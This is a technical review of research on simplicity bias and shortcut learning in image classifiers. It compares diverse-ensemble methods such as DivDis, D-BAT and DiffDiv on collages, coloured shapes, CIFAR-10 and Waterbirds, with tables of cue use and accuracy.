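So far the digit has always been the easier cue, but how easy a cue is also depends on the network. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed which half of the image a network relies on by changing its *activation function*, the curve each unit applies to its input before passing the result on. They did this without a diversity term or several heads. The standard activation function is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

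Teney and colleagues let the curve take almost any shape, typically describing it by about 50 points joined by straight segments. They adjusted the points in two nested loops. The inner loop trained a new network with the current curve, and the outer loop changed the curve so that networks trained with it would do better on a set of validation pictures. Each picture joined an MNIST digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph, and there were ten classes, so guessing gives 10% accuracy. In the training pictures, both halves predicted the label. They learned one curve using validation pictures in which only the digit predicted the label, and another using pictures in which only the photograph did.

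With the ReLU, the network relied on the digit, and its accuracy on the photograph was no better than guessing. It shifted towards the photograph with the activation function learned for photographs, and towards the digit with the one learned for digits. The labels and training pictures were the same in each case. The order in which heads learn cues can therefore depend on the activation function, and a second head that learns to use the photograph in one network may not do so in another.

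The shift was only partial, and the network classified the photographs less accurately than one trained on pictures in which only the photograph predicted the label. The shift also depended on when training stopped, because with enough steps the network went back to relying mainly on the digit. To learn the curve, Teney and colleagues needed labeled validation pictures in which the digit was uninformative. Anyone who has such pictures already knows which cue to avoid and could train the classifier on them directly.

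Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, changed the training procedure instead. Training over several rounds with projected gradient descent, which restricts how the weights can change, got later networks to use the photograph. To check this, Yunis trained simple classifiers to identify the vehicle from the activity in the networks' middle layers. These classifiers did much better on networks from late rounds than on early ones. However, in a separate image-classification test on data unlike the training set, groups of networks trained this way did no better than groups that differed only in their random initialization.

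## Images with three or more cues: collages and coloured shapes

When a picture contains three or more cues, a second head could learn any of several next. Researchers can find out which one it learns by using collages and simple coloured shapes, because they know which cues they put in and can test each one separately.

### Four tiles, four cues

*Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) extended the digit-and-photograph pictures to collages of four tiles. One tile shows a handwritten 0 or 1, one a 0 or 1 from photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset), one a pullover or a coat, and one a car or a truck. The four tiles indicate the same class in all 51,200 training collages. The tiles are greyscale, so a network can't use colour to tell cars from trucks.

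There are four test sets, one per tile. In each, that tile still matches the label and the other three are random. A network's accuracies on the four sets show which tiles it uses. Teney and colleagues also trained the same small network on collages in which only one tile predicted the label, to find out how well it could learn that tile by itself.

Networks trained in the ordinary way used only the handwritten digit. Among 32 networks with different starting weights, the best accuracy on any other tile was about 51% (guessing gives 50%). Several standard penalties on the size of a network's gradients or output scores made no difference. Dropout, which here blanks out random pixels during training, raised the best accuracy on the other tiles to between 53% and 55%.

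Teney and colleagues then added a diversity penalty that works quite differently from those of DivDis, D-BAT and ACE, because it needs no unlabeled target data. For each training picture, the program computes each network's *input gradient*, which records how much the network's highest class score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. It then multiplies the gradients of two networks pixel by pixel and adds up the products:

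$$\delta_{ij}(x)=\nabla_x g_i^{\star}(x)\cdot\nabla_x g_j^{\star}(x)$$

Here $g_i^{\star}$ is the highest class score of network $i$. If one network responds only to the digit tile and another only to the vehicle tile, every product is zero. If both respond to the same stroke in the same way, the sum is large. The training loss adds this quantity, for every pair of networks and every training picture, to the usual classification errors.

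The table gives the accuracy of the best network in each collection on each tile, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Handwritten digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only this tile predicts the label | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
| Ordinary training, 32 networks | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| Gradient penalty, 8 networks | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
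| Gradient penalty, 32 networks | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| Gradient penalty, 96 networks | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |

Even a network trained on vehicles alone got only 68.7%, so the scores are best compared by how far each lies between guessing and its ceiling. With eight networks, the best one for house numbers covered 81% of that distance, compared with 35% for clothing and 31% for vehicles. With 96 networks, the figures were 87%, 79% and 63%. Clothing needed a few dozen networks. Vehicles remained difficult, and increasing the number of networks from 32 to 96 improved the result by less than a percentage point.

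Picking the best of 96 networks on the test set inflates the score only slightly. Each test set has 10,240 collages, so the best of 96 networks guessing at random would score only about 51%. The order in the table is less certain for small collections of networks. With 16 networks, the house-number score dropped to 72.1% and varied by about 10 points from run to run.

The networks also specialised. In the collections of 32, the best network on house numbers scored 79.3% on them, 51.0% on handwritten digits and 51.4% on vehicles, almost exactly as a head that follows one cue would. The best network on vehicles was less specialised. It scored 56.1% on clothing, so it had probably also learned some of that easier cue.

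Teney and colleagues report that more networks relied on the handwritten digit and the clothing than on the other two tiles, even in large collections. More networks therefore used clothing than house numbers, although they could classify clothing less accurately, so the best score for a tile does not show how many networks use it. Perhaps a coat and a pullover differ slightly in the same few places in every picture, while house numbers vary in position and contrast. Those clothing differences would be easy to learn but not very reliable. "The next easiest cue" can thus mean the one that most heads find or the one that some head learns best, and these may be different cues.

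Teney and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rule for choosing the number of networks. Too few may leave a network using several entangled cues, and too many may split one useful cue across several networks. In a follow-up, *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) trained models under an independence constraint and combined the features they found into one model. The user no longer has to choose a single head but still needs outside information to know which features to trust.

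### Trained one at a time, networks stayed on the digit

All of these collage results come from networks trained together. Teney and colleagues had first trained them one after another, but they report in an appendix that each new network differed only marginally from the one before. Each used another pixel of the handwritten digit, and none moved to a different tile, even after a very large number of networks. This account is informal and includes no accuracy figures, but it is a very clear case of later heads finding another low-level cue.

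A 0 and a 1 differ at many pixels, and each of those pixels is a separate cue. A new network can therefore satisfy the gradient penalty by using the other side of the 0, without learning anything about house numbers. It is less clear why joint training avoids this problem. Having to differ from many networks at once can't be the whole explanation, because Teney and colleagues also tried penalising each new network for its similarity to all the earlier ones and got the same result. Networks trained together may diverge before any of them comes to rely on the digit.

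Pagliardini and colleagues gave the opposite advice for D-BAT, which they train sequentially. The two penalties fail in different cases. D-BAT compares the heads' answers on target pictures, so a second head that uses a different part of the same digit would still give the same answers as the first and receive the full penalty. The gradient penalty compares which pixels the heads depend on in the training pictures, so it counts those two heads as different.

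Yunis found something similar on the way to the photograph in the digit-and-photograph pictures. Yunis trained a small four-layer network to convergence, took the three strongest input directions of each weight matrix (its top singular vectors), and kept the next network from using them. If the columns of $\tilde V$ are the directions collected so far, each update to a weight matrix $W$ becomes

$$\nabla W\leftarrow \nabla W\,(I-\tilde V\tilde V^{\top}),$$

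which removes any change along those directions. Every round starts with fresh weights and a longer list of blocked directions.

To find out which half each network used, Yunis replaced either the digit or the photograph with one from the wrong class and kept the label. In early rounds, swapping the digits produced an error rate of nearly 100%, while swapping the photographs made no difference. In late rounds, swapping the photographs produced an error rate above 60%, while swapping the digits produced a lower error rate than guessing would.

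Yunis plotted the strongest directions in the first layer. In the first round, they looked like a 0 and a 1. In the middle rounds, they became increasingly fine curve detectors, still in the digit half of the image. The networks began using the photograph only after little usable signal remained in the digit. Stopping after two or three rounds would have produced several different heads that all relied on strokes of the digit.

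The result also depended on blocking directions within each weight matrix. When Yunis treated all the weights as one long vector and made the updates orthogonal to earlier ones, the networks never learned the photograph. That vector has so many dimensions that a network can satisfy this condition and still use the same cues.

For larger networks, Yunis measured only accuracy on a new task and the similarity of internal activations, so we don't know which cues the later networks used. Blocking directions may have failed in these networks because a network can learn the same features in a different arrangement. Penalising similar activations worked better, raising accuracy on the new task from 29.8% for ordinary ensembles to 35.7%. The gain could come from recognisable objects, more textures, or both.

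### The order of colour, size, shape and orientation

The gradient penalty suits collages because each cue has its own tile. But an object's colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so two networks could have similar input gradients while using different cues. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, studied cues of this kind and measured which one an ordinary network uses when several predict the label equally well. They did not train diverse heads.

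Their test takes its name and idea from the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a psychological test in which people work out an unstated rule for sorting cards. The pictures come from a coloured version of dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes on a black background. In the training pictures, each class has its own colour, size, shape and orientation, while position varies at random. For example, class 1 might contain small white squares, class 2 medium red ellipses and class 3 large blue hearts. If the trained network is then given a small blue ellipse, a prediction of class 1 shows that it used size, class 2 shape, and class 3 colour.

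Scimeca and colleagues tested every combination in this way and scored each network once against the labels for each cue. With three classes, a network that uses only colour scores 100% on colour and 33.3% on each other cue. A plain feedforward network and a vision transformer had almost exactly these scores. A ResNet20, a standard convolutional network, also relied mainly on colour, but it used size slightly, then shape, then orientation. When Scimeca and colleagues removed colour as a predictor, the networks switched to size.

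Scimeca and colleagues trained each network ten times from different starting weights and found the same ranking each time. They argue that far more settings of the weights produce a colour classifier than an orientation classifier, so a random start is very likely to lead to colour.

They supported this with an experiment on the ResNet20. They first trained a network to use orientation by showing it pictures in which only orientation predicted the label. They then disturbed its weights by a chosen amount and retrained it on pictures in which all the cues predicted the label. The more they disturbed the weights, the more the network shifted to colour. A network that started from the colour solution kept using colour even after large disturbances. The orientation network withstood the least disturbance. Shape withstood slightly more than size, which differed a little from the order in which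 the networks had favoured the cues.

Ranking the cues by complexity gives a similar order. Scimeca and colleagues looked for the smallest ResNet20 that could learn each labeling with less than 1% training error. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. Each cue needed roughly four or more times as many parameters as the one before it, so the order is clear.

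These results suggest that, if shape were the intended concept in these pictures, a second head would avoid colour but rely on size instead of shape.

### Using generated pictures to move heads off colour

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2023) tested ensembles on the same coloured shapes. Its method, DiffDiv, also tries to solve the problem of finding unlabeled target data. It trains a diffusion model (a program that learns to produce pictures by gradually removing noise) on the correlated training pictures. These contain only matching combinations, but some generated pictures have new ones, such as a heart in a colour that never occurred with hearts in training. DiffDiv makes the classifiers disagree on 3,000 of the generated pictures.

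How often new combinations appear depends on how long the diffusion model trains. Early on, it produces many unusual combinations, but the pictures are poor. Later, the pictures improve while some combinations are still new. With enough training, the model mostly reproduces the training data. The user therefore has to stop training after the pictures improve but before the new combinations mostly disappear. The length of training changes the mix rate, which nobody sets directly.

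Scimeca and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-18 networks together under each of five diversity terms. One term is the mutual information from DivDis, and the others push the networks' probabilities apart using different distance measures. They assigned each network to the cue on which it scored highest. The last column gives the average accuracy on new pictures in which all four cues still agree.

| Diversity term | Colour | Size | Shape | Orientation | Accuracy when cues agree |
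|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Mutual information | 94 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 91.6% |
| Cross-entropy | 96 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 85.6% |
| KL divergence | 89 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 78.6% |
| L1 distance | 89 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 78.4% |
| L2 distance | 93 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 76.2% |

In each ensemble, at most 11 of the 100 networks relied on a cue other than colour. With only four cues, many networks must share one, but that doesn't explain why around 90 share colour. Across the five ensembles, 39 networks relied on another cue, and for 32 of them it was size, the cue that ordinary networks use when colour is unavailable. Scimeca and colleagues also ran the experiment with real pictures in which the cues varied independently. There, 49 networks relied on a cue other than colour, and 40 of those used size. The proportion using size is 82% in both experiments, so the use of generated pictures was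 not the reason that so few networks relied on shape.

The average accuracy of 78% in the last column is a reason to be careful with these counts. When all the cues agree, a network that has properly learned any one of them should get every picture right, so this average means that some networks no longer fit the labels well. A network also counts as a size network even if size is only the highest of four low scores, so the 32 size networks may not all classify size well. They are unlikely to be just noise, though, because networks that scored at random would have spread more evenly over size, shape and orientation.

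An earlier set of these experiments shows the same trade-off more starkly, as stronger pressure moved a few networks to harder cues but considerably reduced accuracy. In *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) found that 25 of 100 networks switched from colour under the KL term, 15 to size, 6 to orientation and 4 to shape. Average accuracy on pictures with agreeing cues fell to 61.8%. The mutual-information term kept accuracy at 90.4%, but only 6 networks switched, all to size.

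DiffDiv gave a similar result on photographs of faces, where the labels for ethnicity, gender and age all agreed in training. Without a diversity term, all 100 networks scored highest on ethnicity. When the diversity term used generated faces, between 2 and 23 networks scored highest on another cue, almost all of them on gender and at most one on age. When it used real faces with new combinations of the cues, up to 38 did. Matching networks to cues is less reliable here, because the 2021 study found that none of the three cues fully accounted for the networks' accuracy on these faces, so some networks were presumably using a fourth, unlabeled cue.

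DiffDiv also uses some extra data. Scimeca and colleagues chose the weight of each diversity term using real pictures in which the cues no longer agreed. A user with only correlated training pictures would not have these.

### More data can change the preferred cue

The order of cues looks fixed in the coloured shapes, where every cue predicts the label perfectly. When some cues are more reliable than others, it can depend on the number of training examples. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. A description has two parts, the classifier itself and the corrections for whatever it fails to predict. For $N$ examples, the total length is

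$$L(p)+N\,d(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe classifier $p$ and $d(p)$ is the average number of bits per example needed to correct it.

Suppose a colour classifier takes 100 bits to describe and 0.5 bits per example to correct, while a digit classifier takes 2,100 bits to describe and 0.1 bits per example to correct. The colour classifier has the shorter total below 5,000 examples, and the digit classifier has the shorter total above that. This threshold is the 2,000 extra bits needed to describe the digit classifier divided by the 0.4 bits it saves per example.

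Marty and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits that a network had to sort into low and high. In some versions of the data, the shortcut was colour, a simple but less reliable cue, and more training data helped because networks moved from colour to the digit. In other versions, the shortcut was a watermark in the last column of pixels, which was very reliable but complicated because the network had to memorise many patterns. More data then hurt, because networks moved from the digit to the watermark. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although real networks switched gradually instead of all at once.

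When colour and digit are completely correlated, both predict every label, so neither needs corrections and the saving per example in the formula is zero. The two totals then differ by the same 2,000 bits however large $N$ becomes, so more examples of the same kind never make the digit worth learning. This fits the collages, where no ordinary network learned to use any cue other than the handwritten digit, even with 51,200 examples.

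Marty and colleagues measured cue use directly, by testing on sets in which only one cue predicted the label and by shuffling one cue at a time. They did this only in single networks and did not test what a second head would learn.

### A stronger cue and a different optimizer

Networks don't always learn the simplest cue first. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) added one bright pixel to each handwritten digit, in a different place for each of the ten classes. A convolutional network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard way of adjusting weights in small steps, relied on the digit for most of the early training and still favoured it at the end. It did so even though reading a pixel's position sounds much easier than recognising a digit.

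Dragutinović and colleagues explain this by the *strength* of a cue, roughly the size of the signal it gives the network. Their mathematical analysis covers linear networks, in which gradient descent learns the strongest pattern first and then the others in turn. A whole digit covers many pixels, so it can give a stronger signal than a single pixel even though it is harder to describe.

Muon, a newer optimizer, breaks each update to a weight matrix into separate directions and makes them all equally large, so weak patterns grow as fast as strong ones. The network trained with Muon began to use the pixel earlier and eventually relied on it more than on the digit. Dragutinović and colleagues measured this by giving each test digit the pixel of another class and recording whether the network's prediction matched the digit or the pixel.

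With a faint pixel, SGD reached higher accuracy than Muon on digits without the pixel. When they made the pixel bright enough, Muon did better, because SGD then learned the pixel first. So neither optimizer is better at avoiding shortcuts in general. SGD tends to learn one thing at a time, which helps it learn the digit when the shortcut is the weaker cue but hinders it when the shortcut is the stronger one. These results again measure cue use in single networks, compared at the point when each did best on digits without the pixel. Choosing that point requires already knowing that the digit is the intended concept.

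Changing the optimizer or the contrast of the pictures might lead a second head to find a different cue. Switching to the Muon optimizer may not help much on its own, because Yunis trained successive networks with it on the digit-and-photograph pictures, without blocking any directions, and they still ignored the photograph.

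## CIFAR-10 with a colour shortcut: diverse heads that miss the objects

In the collages and coloured shapes, researchers chose the cues and could test a head against each one. Ordinary photographs contain many cues that nobody has listed, but researchers can still test whether a head has learned a regular pattern in them and whether that kind of network learns the pattern easily. Benoit and colleagues did this for D-BAT and DivDis on CIFAR-10 photographs and found that the heads had learned regular patterns, but mostly not the objects.

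### The agreement score

Training accuracy doesn't show whether a labeling suits a network, because large networks can fit almost any labels. Yunis, for example, trained a fully connected network to zero error on true labels and also on random ones. The difference between true and random labels appears on new pictures, where there is little reason to expect two networks that have memorised random labels to give the same answer.

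Atanov, Filatov and colleagues (2022), in *Task Discovery*, use this difference to score a labeling. They train two networks on the same labels from different random starts and count how often the two agree on new pictures. For a labeling $\tau$, the *agreement score* is

$$\mathrm{AS}(\tau)=\mathbb{E}_{w_1,w_2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\big[f(x;w_1)=f(x;w_2)\big],$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the weights of the two trained networks, $f(x;w)$ is a network's answer for picture $x$, and the bracket is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. With two equally common classes, unrelated answers give a score of about 0.5.

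Suppose every car in the training pictures is red and every truck is blue, and two networks both learn to tell them apart by colour. They then see ten new vehicles in mixed colours and disagree only about a purple one. Their agreement score is 0.9, although each network gets only about half of the vehicles right. The formula for the score doesn't use the correct labels.

A high score is therefore necessary for high accuracy but not sufficient. With two classes, two networks can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so networks that are each 90% accurate must agree on at least 80% of the pictures. But two networks can agree on every picture and both be wrong.

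To check that the score separates meaningful labelings from random ones, Atanov and colleagues divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five in 20 ways and also made 20 random labelings. With a ResNet-18, the class-based labelings scored about 0.85 and the random ones close to 0.5.

### Easy labelings that match no human category

*Task discovery* searches for labelings with a high agreement score. One network proposes a labeling. The program trains two new networks on it for 50 steps, measures how well they agree, and adjusts the labeling to make them agree more. A second term in the objective rewards differences between labelings, because repeated searches otherwise return much the same one.

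On CIFAR-10, the search produced 32 labelings that networks learned about as consistently as the classes. They were almost as different from one another as possible, with an average similarity of 0.51 on a scale whose minimum is 0.5. Some seemed to follow colour, including one that separated pictures with blue sky or water from orange pictures. Many others had no obvious interpretation. The search found no close match for most of the class-based labelings.

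A network can easily learn a labeling even if a person comparing the two groups of pictures would probably see no pattern. Atanov and colleagues labeled each picture by whether one fixed pixel was greener than a threshold. This labeling had an agreement score of about 0.98, and a network trained on it was 96% accurate on new pictures. Its accuracy hardly changed when they replaced all the other pixels with noise, but fell to 50% when they randomised that one pixel.

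The discovered labelings also seem to be lower-level than the classes. For a ResNet-18 and a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP, a plain network of fully connected layers), the discovered labelings' agreement scores barely changed when the new pictures were textures, satellite images or computer-drawn scenes. The scores of the class-based labelings varied much more. We would expect this if the discovered labelings depend on colour or texture, which satellite images also have, while the classes depend on objects that satellite images lack.

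These labelings make effective shortcuts. Atanov and colleagues trained networks only on pictures where a discovered labeling agreed with the class labels, then tested them on pictures where the two disagreed. According to Benoit and colleagues, accuracy on the class labels was about 20% with this split, compared with about 80% with an ordinary random split. The networks had mostly learned the discovered labeling. Across many pairs of labelings, networks tended to learn the one with the higher agreement score. When the two scores were close, they often learned neither, but separately trained networks still agreed with each other, so they had learned some third labeling.

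The network affects which labelings are easy to learn. When the search started from the features of a network pretrained to ignore changes of colour, more of its labelings resembled the classes, and one grouped vehicles against different backgrounds. *The Pursuit of Human Labeling* (2023) searches for labelings that a linear classifier can learn from the features of two pretrained networks. Without any labels, its method recovered the CIFAR-10 classes about as well as a supervised baseline. *Let Go of Your Labels with Unsupervised Transfer* (2024) also searches for such labelings, using the features of large pretrained models. An easily learned labeling can therefore match human categories, provided the features already make those categories easy to separate.

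### What the diverse heads learned

Benoit and colleagues used one of the discovered labelings, which they describe as colour, as a shortcut. They divided the ten classes into two groups of five to make the intended labels. Colour always matched class in the labeled pictures but was unrelated to it in the unlabeled ones, so the mix rate was 0.5. The networks had no pretraining.

After training the heads, Benoit and colleagues treated each head's answers as a labeling and used fresh networks of the same type to measure its agreement score on held-out pictures. For comparison, they also measured the scores of the true classes and of a labeling that matched the true classes on the labeled pictures but was random elsewhere. They repeated the experiment with an MLP and a *vision transformer* (ViT), a network that divides a picture into patches and compares them with one another.

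| Labeling | ResNet: agreement | ResNet: accuracy | MLP: agreement | MLP: accuracy | ViT: agreement | ViT: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True classes | 0.83 | 100% | 0.80 | 100% | 0.76 | 100% |
| Random outside the labeled pictures | 0.63 | 50% | – | – | – | – |
| D-BAT head | 0.82 | 60.1% | 0.89 | 56.1% | 0.90 | 59.2% |
| DivDis head | 0.81 | 57.3% | 0.85 | 58.3% | 0.87 | 57.7% |

The accuracy columns show how often each labeling matches the true classes on held-out pictures. The partly random labeling has an agreement score above 0.5, presumably because some of its labels are true and the fresh networks can learn from them.

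The heads' labelings are almost as easy to learn consistently as the true classes with the ResNet, and easier with the MLP and the ViT. This fits the idea that the heads settle on labelings that suit the network, even while the diversity term pushes them apart. However, accuracy is only 6 to 10 percentage points above guessing.

Some of the shortfall arises because the photographs are hard to classify. A ResNet trained on the true classes can't be more than about 91.5% accurate here, by the relation between accuracy and agreement given earlier. A more realistic ceiling may be the roughly 80% that networks reached with an ordinary random split. The D-BAT head's accuracy is about a third of the way from chance to that 80%, and the DivDis head's is about a quarter of the way.

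An unfavourable mix rate might explain the D-BAT result, since D-BAT did best on the digit-and-photograph pictures when every target picture was mismatched. It can't easily explain the DivDis result, because DivDis did best on those pictures at a mix rate of 0.5. A more likely explanation is that CIFAR-10 photographs give a second head many more ways to differ from a colour head. Brightness, texture and background layout can vary independently of colour, and a head could combine several of them. Benoit and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

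The agreement scores of 0.82 and 0.81 show that the diversity term hadn't driven the heads to arbitrary answers, but they don't show that the heads had found a meaningful cue, because random labels are easy to beat. Atanov and colleagues also took untrained networks, ranked the pictures by each network's output, and called the top half one class. These labelings also had agreement scores of about 0.85. Perhaps the answers of almost any network are easy for a similar network to learn.

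### Which cue gives 60%?

Neither the agreement score nor the accuracy identifies the cue a head uses. Swapping a labeling's two classes does not change its agreement score, so a colour head and an inverted colour head have the same score. Very different heads can also have the same accuracy on the class labels, as in the earlier examples. In the examples below, colour and class agree in half of the test pictures (matched) and disagree in the other half (mismatched).

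| Possible head | Matched pictures right | Mismatched pictures right | Accuracy on class labels | Accuracy on colour labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly follows colour | 100% | 20% | 60% | 90% |
| Recognises objects poorly | 60% | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Mostly inverts colour | 20% | 100% | 60% | 10% |

The second row would also describe a head that uses a new cue weakly related to the classes. Scoring the heads on the colour labels would distinguish the three rows, but Benoit and colleagues report only accuracy on the class labels. The experiment shows that the heads mostly missed the classes but still gave regular answers. It does not prove that the second head learned texture or any other particular low-level cue.

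The intended labeling is also odd. CIFAR-10 has six kinds of animal and four of vehicle, so two groups of five can't separate animals from vehicles. In another experiment in the same paper, one group contains aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer, and the other contains dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. A network has to learn several kinds of object and then an arbitrary grouping of them. A head that misses this grouping might still find a more natural concept, such as whether a picture shows a bird. Pretraining could also help, as it did considerably in the bird tests in a later section.

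### Seven diverse heads that are no better than guessing

The CIFAR-10 heads were at least regular, which the diversity requirement does not guarantee. The theorem of Benoit and colleagues described earlier shows that there can be $2N-1$ diverse heads on $N$ new pictures, none of them better than guessing. A case with four pictures shows how this works.

Take $N=4$, and suppose that the first two pictures belong to class 0 and the last two to class 1. The correct answers are then 0011. The Hadamard code for four positions contains this string and seven others:

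| Answers for the four pictures | Number right |
|---|---|
| 0011 (the true labels) | 4 |
| 0000 | 2 |
| 1111 | 2 |
| 0101 | 2 |
| 1010 | 2 |
| 0110 | 2 |
| 1001 | 2 |
| 1100 | 0 |

Any two of the eight strings match in either two positions or none. One of the eight is the true labels, so the other seven are diverse heads with an accuracy of 50% or less.

If the true labels were 0001, which isn't on the list, flipping the last answer in all eight strings would turn 0000 into 0001, and the other seven strings would again get at most two pictures right.

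The actual losses are stricter than the theorem's condition. DivDis's balance term penalises 0000 and 1111, and its mutual-information term penalises exact opposites. But 0101 and 0110 satisfy both terms, since each predicts both classes equally often and the pair produces every combination of answers once. The pair 0101 and 1010 would satisfy D-BAT. In both pairs, each head gets half the pictures right.

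Benoit and colleagues extend the result to any prime number of classes $q$, when the number of new pictures is a power of $q$. With three classes and nine new pictures, there can be 26 such heads, none of them more than one-third accurate. (In the two-class case, the construction requires $N$ to be 1, 2 or a multiple of 4, although the theorem's wording doesn't mention this.)

The theorem proves only that such heads exist, and the CIFAR-10 experiment suggests that training usually doesn't produce them. Atanov and colleagues tried 20 random labelings, which are a fair sample of all possible labelings. These had agreement scores near 0.5, so labelings that networks learn consistently must be rare. The D-BAT and DivDis heads nevertheless produced labelings of this rare kind, presumably because the network's inductive bias favours them.

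### Changing which network succeeds

If the network's inductive biases matter this much, replacing the network should change the result. Comparing two networks only on human categories can understate how much they differ. Atanov and colleagues found that the agreement scores of a ResNet-18 and an MLP had a correlation of 0.8 across class-based labelings, but only 0.17 when they included the labelings discovered for the ResNet-18.

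Benoit and colleagues used this difference to make D-BAT succeed with one network and fail with the other. They started with two discovered labelings, one that an MLP learned more consistently and one that a ResNet18 learned more consistently. Both had higher agreement scores than the true classes. For the labeled data, they used about 12,000 CIFAR-10 pictures on which both labelings agreed with the true classes.

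To strengthen the effect, they trained each network on those pictures in the ordinary way, then used its predictions as its new labeling of the other pictures. This made D-BAT's first model very likely to follow the MLP labeling if it was an MLP, and the ResNet labeling if it was a ResNet18.

They then chose two sets of about 24,000 unlabeled pictures. In one, the classes were always the opposite of the MLP labeling and unrelated to the ResNet labeling. In the other, the two labelings were swapped. The table gives D-BAT's accuracy on held-out pictures chosen the same way as the unlabeled ones.

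| Unlabeled pictures | MLP | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Classes oppose the MLP labeling | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| Classes oppose the ResNet labeling | 55.4% | 77.0% |

Changing only the unlabeled pictures lowers the MLP's accuracy from 89.2% to 55.4% and raises the ResNet18's from 56.7% to 77.0%. D-BAT does well when the classes contradict what its first model has learned (a mix rate of 1 between the two labelings). It does badly when they are unrelated (a mix rate of 0.5), as it did with digits and photographs. The two networks respond in opposite ways because the relevant mix rate depends on what the first model learns, which the network determines. Someone choosing unlabeled pictures would therefore need to know in advance what the first model will learn.

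The high scores don't necessarily mean that the second model recognised the objects. When the classes always oppose the first model's labeling, as they also do in the test pictures, reversing the first model's answer is always correct. A second model could therefore memorise the labeled pictures and reverse the first model's answers on the rest. The 89.2% is suspicious because it is close to the limit for an MLP trained directly on the true classes, whose agreement score of 0.80 in the earlier experiment implies an accuracy of at most 90%. The comparison is only rough, because that limit comes from a different selection of pictures. Testing the second model on new pictures for which the classes and the first model's labeling agree would show whether it reverses the answers, since it would then get those pictures wrong.

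The exchange was less complete when a vision transformer replaced the MLP. When the classes opposed the transformer's labeling, the transformer scored 76.4% and the ResNet18 scored 58.1%. When they opposed the ResNet18's labeling, the ResNet18 scored 79.0%, but the transformer still reached 68.1%.

Benoit and colleagues designed these datasets knowing what each network would learn, so such extreme ones are unlikely to arise by accident. They also tested mixtures between the two extremes for the MLP and the ResNet18. As the unlabeled pictures gradually shifted from one set to the other, one network's accuracy rose and the other's fell roughly linearly. They expect DivDis to depend on the network in a similar way but didn't test this, because DivDis trains its heads together and so has no fixed first model to design the data around.

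## Waterbirds: bird or background

The CIFAR-10 heads had to find an arbitrary grouping of ten kinds of object, and their networks started from random weights. Waterbirds gives a second head a better chance because it has two cues that people can easily name, the bird and the background, and researchers usually start from a network already trained to classify other photographs.

Each picture is a cut-out bird pasted onto a scene, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. *Just Train Twice* (2021), which introduced the JTT method, lists the categories. Waterbirds are seabirds, such as albatrosses, gulls and puffins, and waterfowl, such as mallards and grebes. All other birds are landbirds. The water scenes show oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of the birds have a matching background. *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives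 the size of each group:

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |

(Some papers, including that of Lee and colleagues, swap the two kinds of bird when they list the training counts.)

Lee and colleagues made a completely correlated version, Waterbirds-CC, by removing the mismatched pictures from the training set. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) uses a similar version that is as large as the original training set, with 3,694 landbirds on land and 1,101 waterbirds on water. Lee and colleagues used the original validation pictures as their unlabeled target data. In these pictures, half the birds of each kind have the wrong background, so the mix rate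 is 0.5 and the two cues are independent, which suits DivDis.

Most of the results are worst-group accuracies, meaning a classifier's accuracy on whichever of the four groups it handles worst. A perfect bird classifier scores 100%, while a perfect background classifier scores 0% because it gets every mismatched picture wrong. As in the earlier tests, a low score doesn't identify the cue. A head that answers "waterbird" only when both the bird and the background indicate it also scores 0%, because it misses every waterbird on land. A head that ignored the picture and answered "waterbird" at random 23% of the time, the share of waterbirds in the training labels, would get only 23% of the waterbirds right.

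The background is probably mostly a low-level cue. Open water tends to be smooth and blue or grey, and forest tends to be green and finely detailed, so local colour and texture should separate most of the scenes. Some lake pictures presumably have trees along the shore, and a network may need the layout of the scene to tell those from forest pictures. The experiments below treat the whole scene as one cue, so they can't show how much colour, texture and layout each matter.

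The bird also provides low-level cues. Many gulls and terns are white and grey, so plumage colour alone would identify some of the waterbirds. A head with high worst-group accuracy must be using the bird, but it may not be recognising species or even shapes.

### DivDis finds the bird

Lee and colleagues trained DivDis with two heads on Waterbirds-CC, and the better head reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%. A plain ensemble of two networks reached 34.8%, or 36.0% with DivDis's head selection. Their own implementation of Teney and colleagues' gradient penalty reached 33.4%. Choosing the better of two networks helps little if both rely on the background, so nearly all of DivDis's advantage comes from training the heads to differ.

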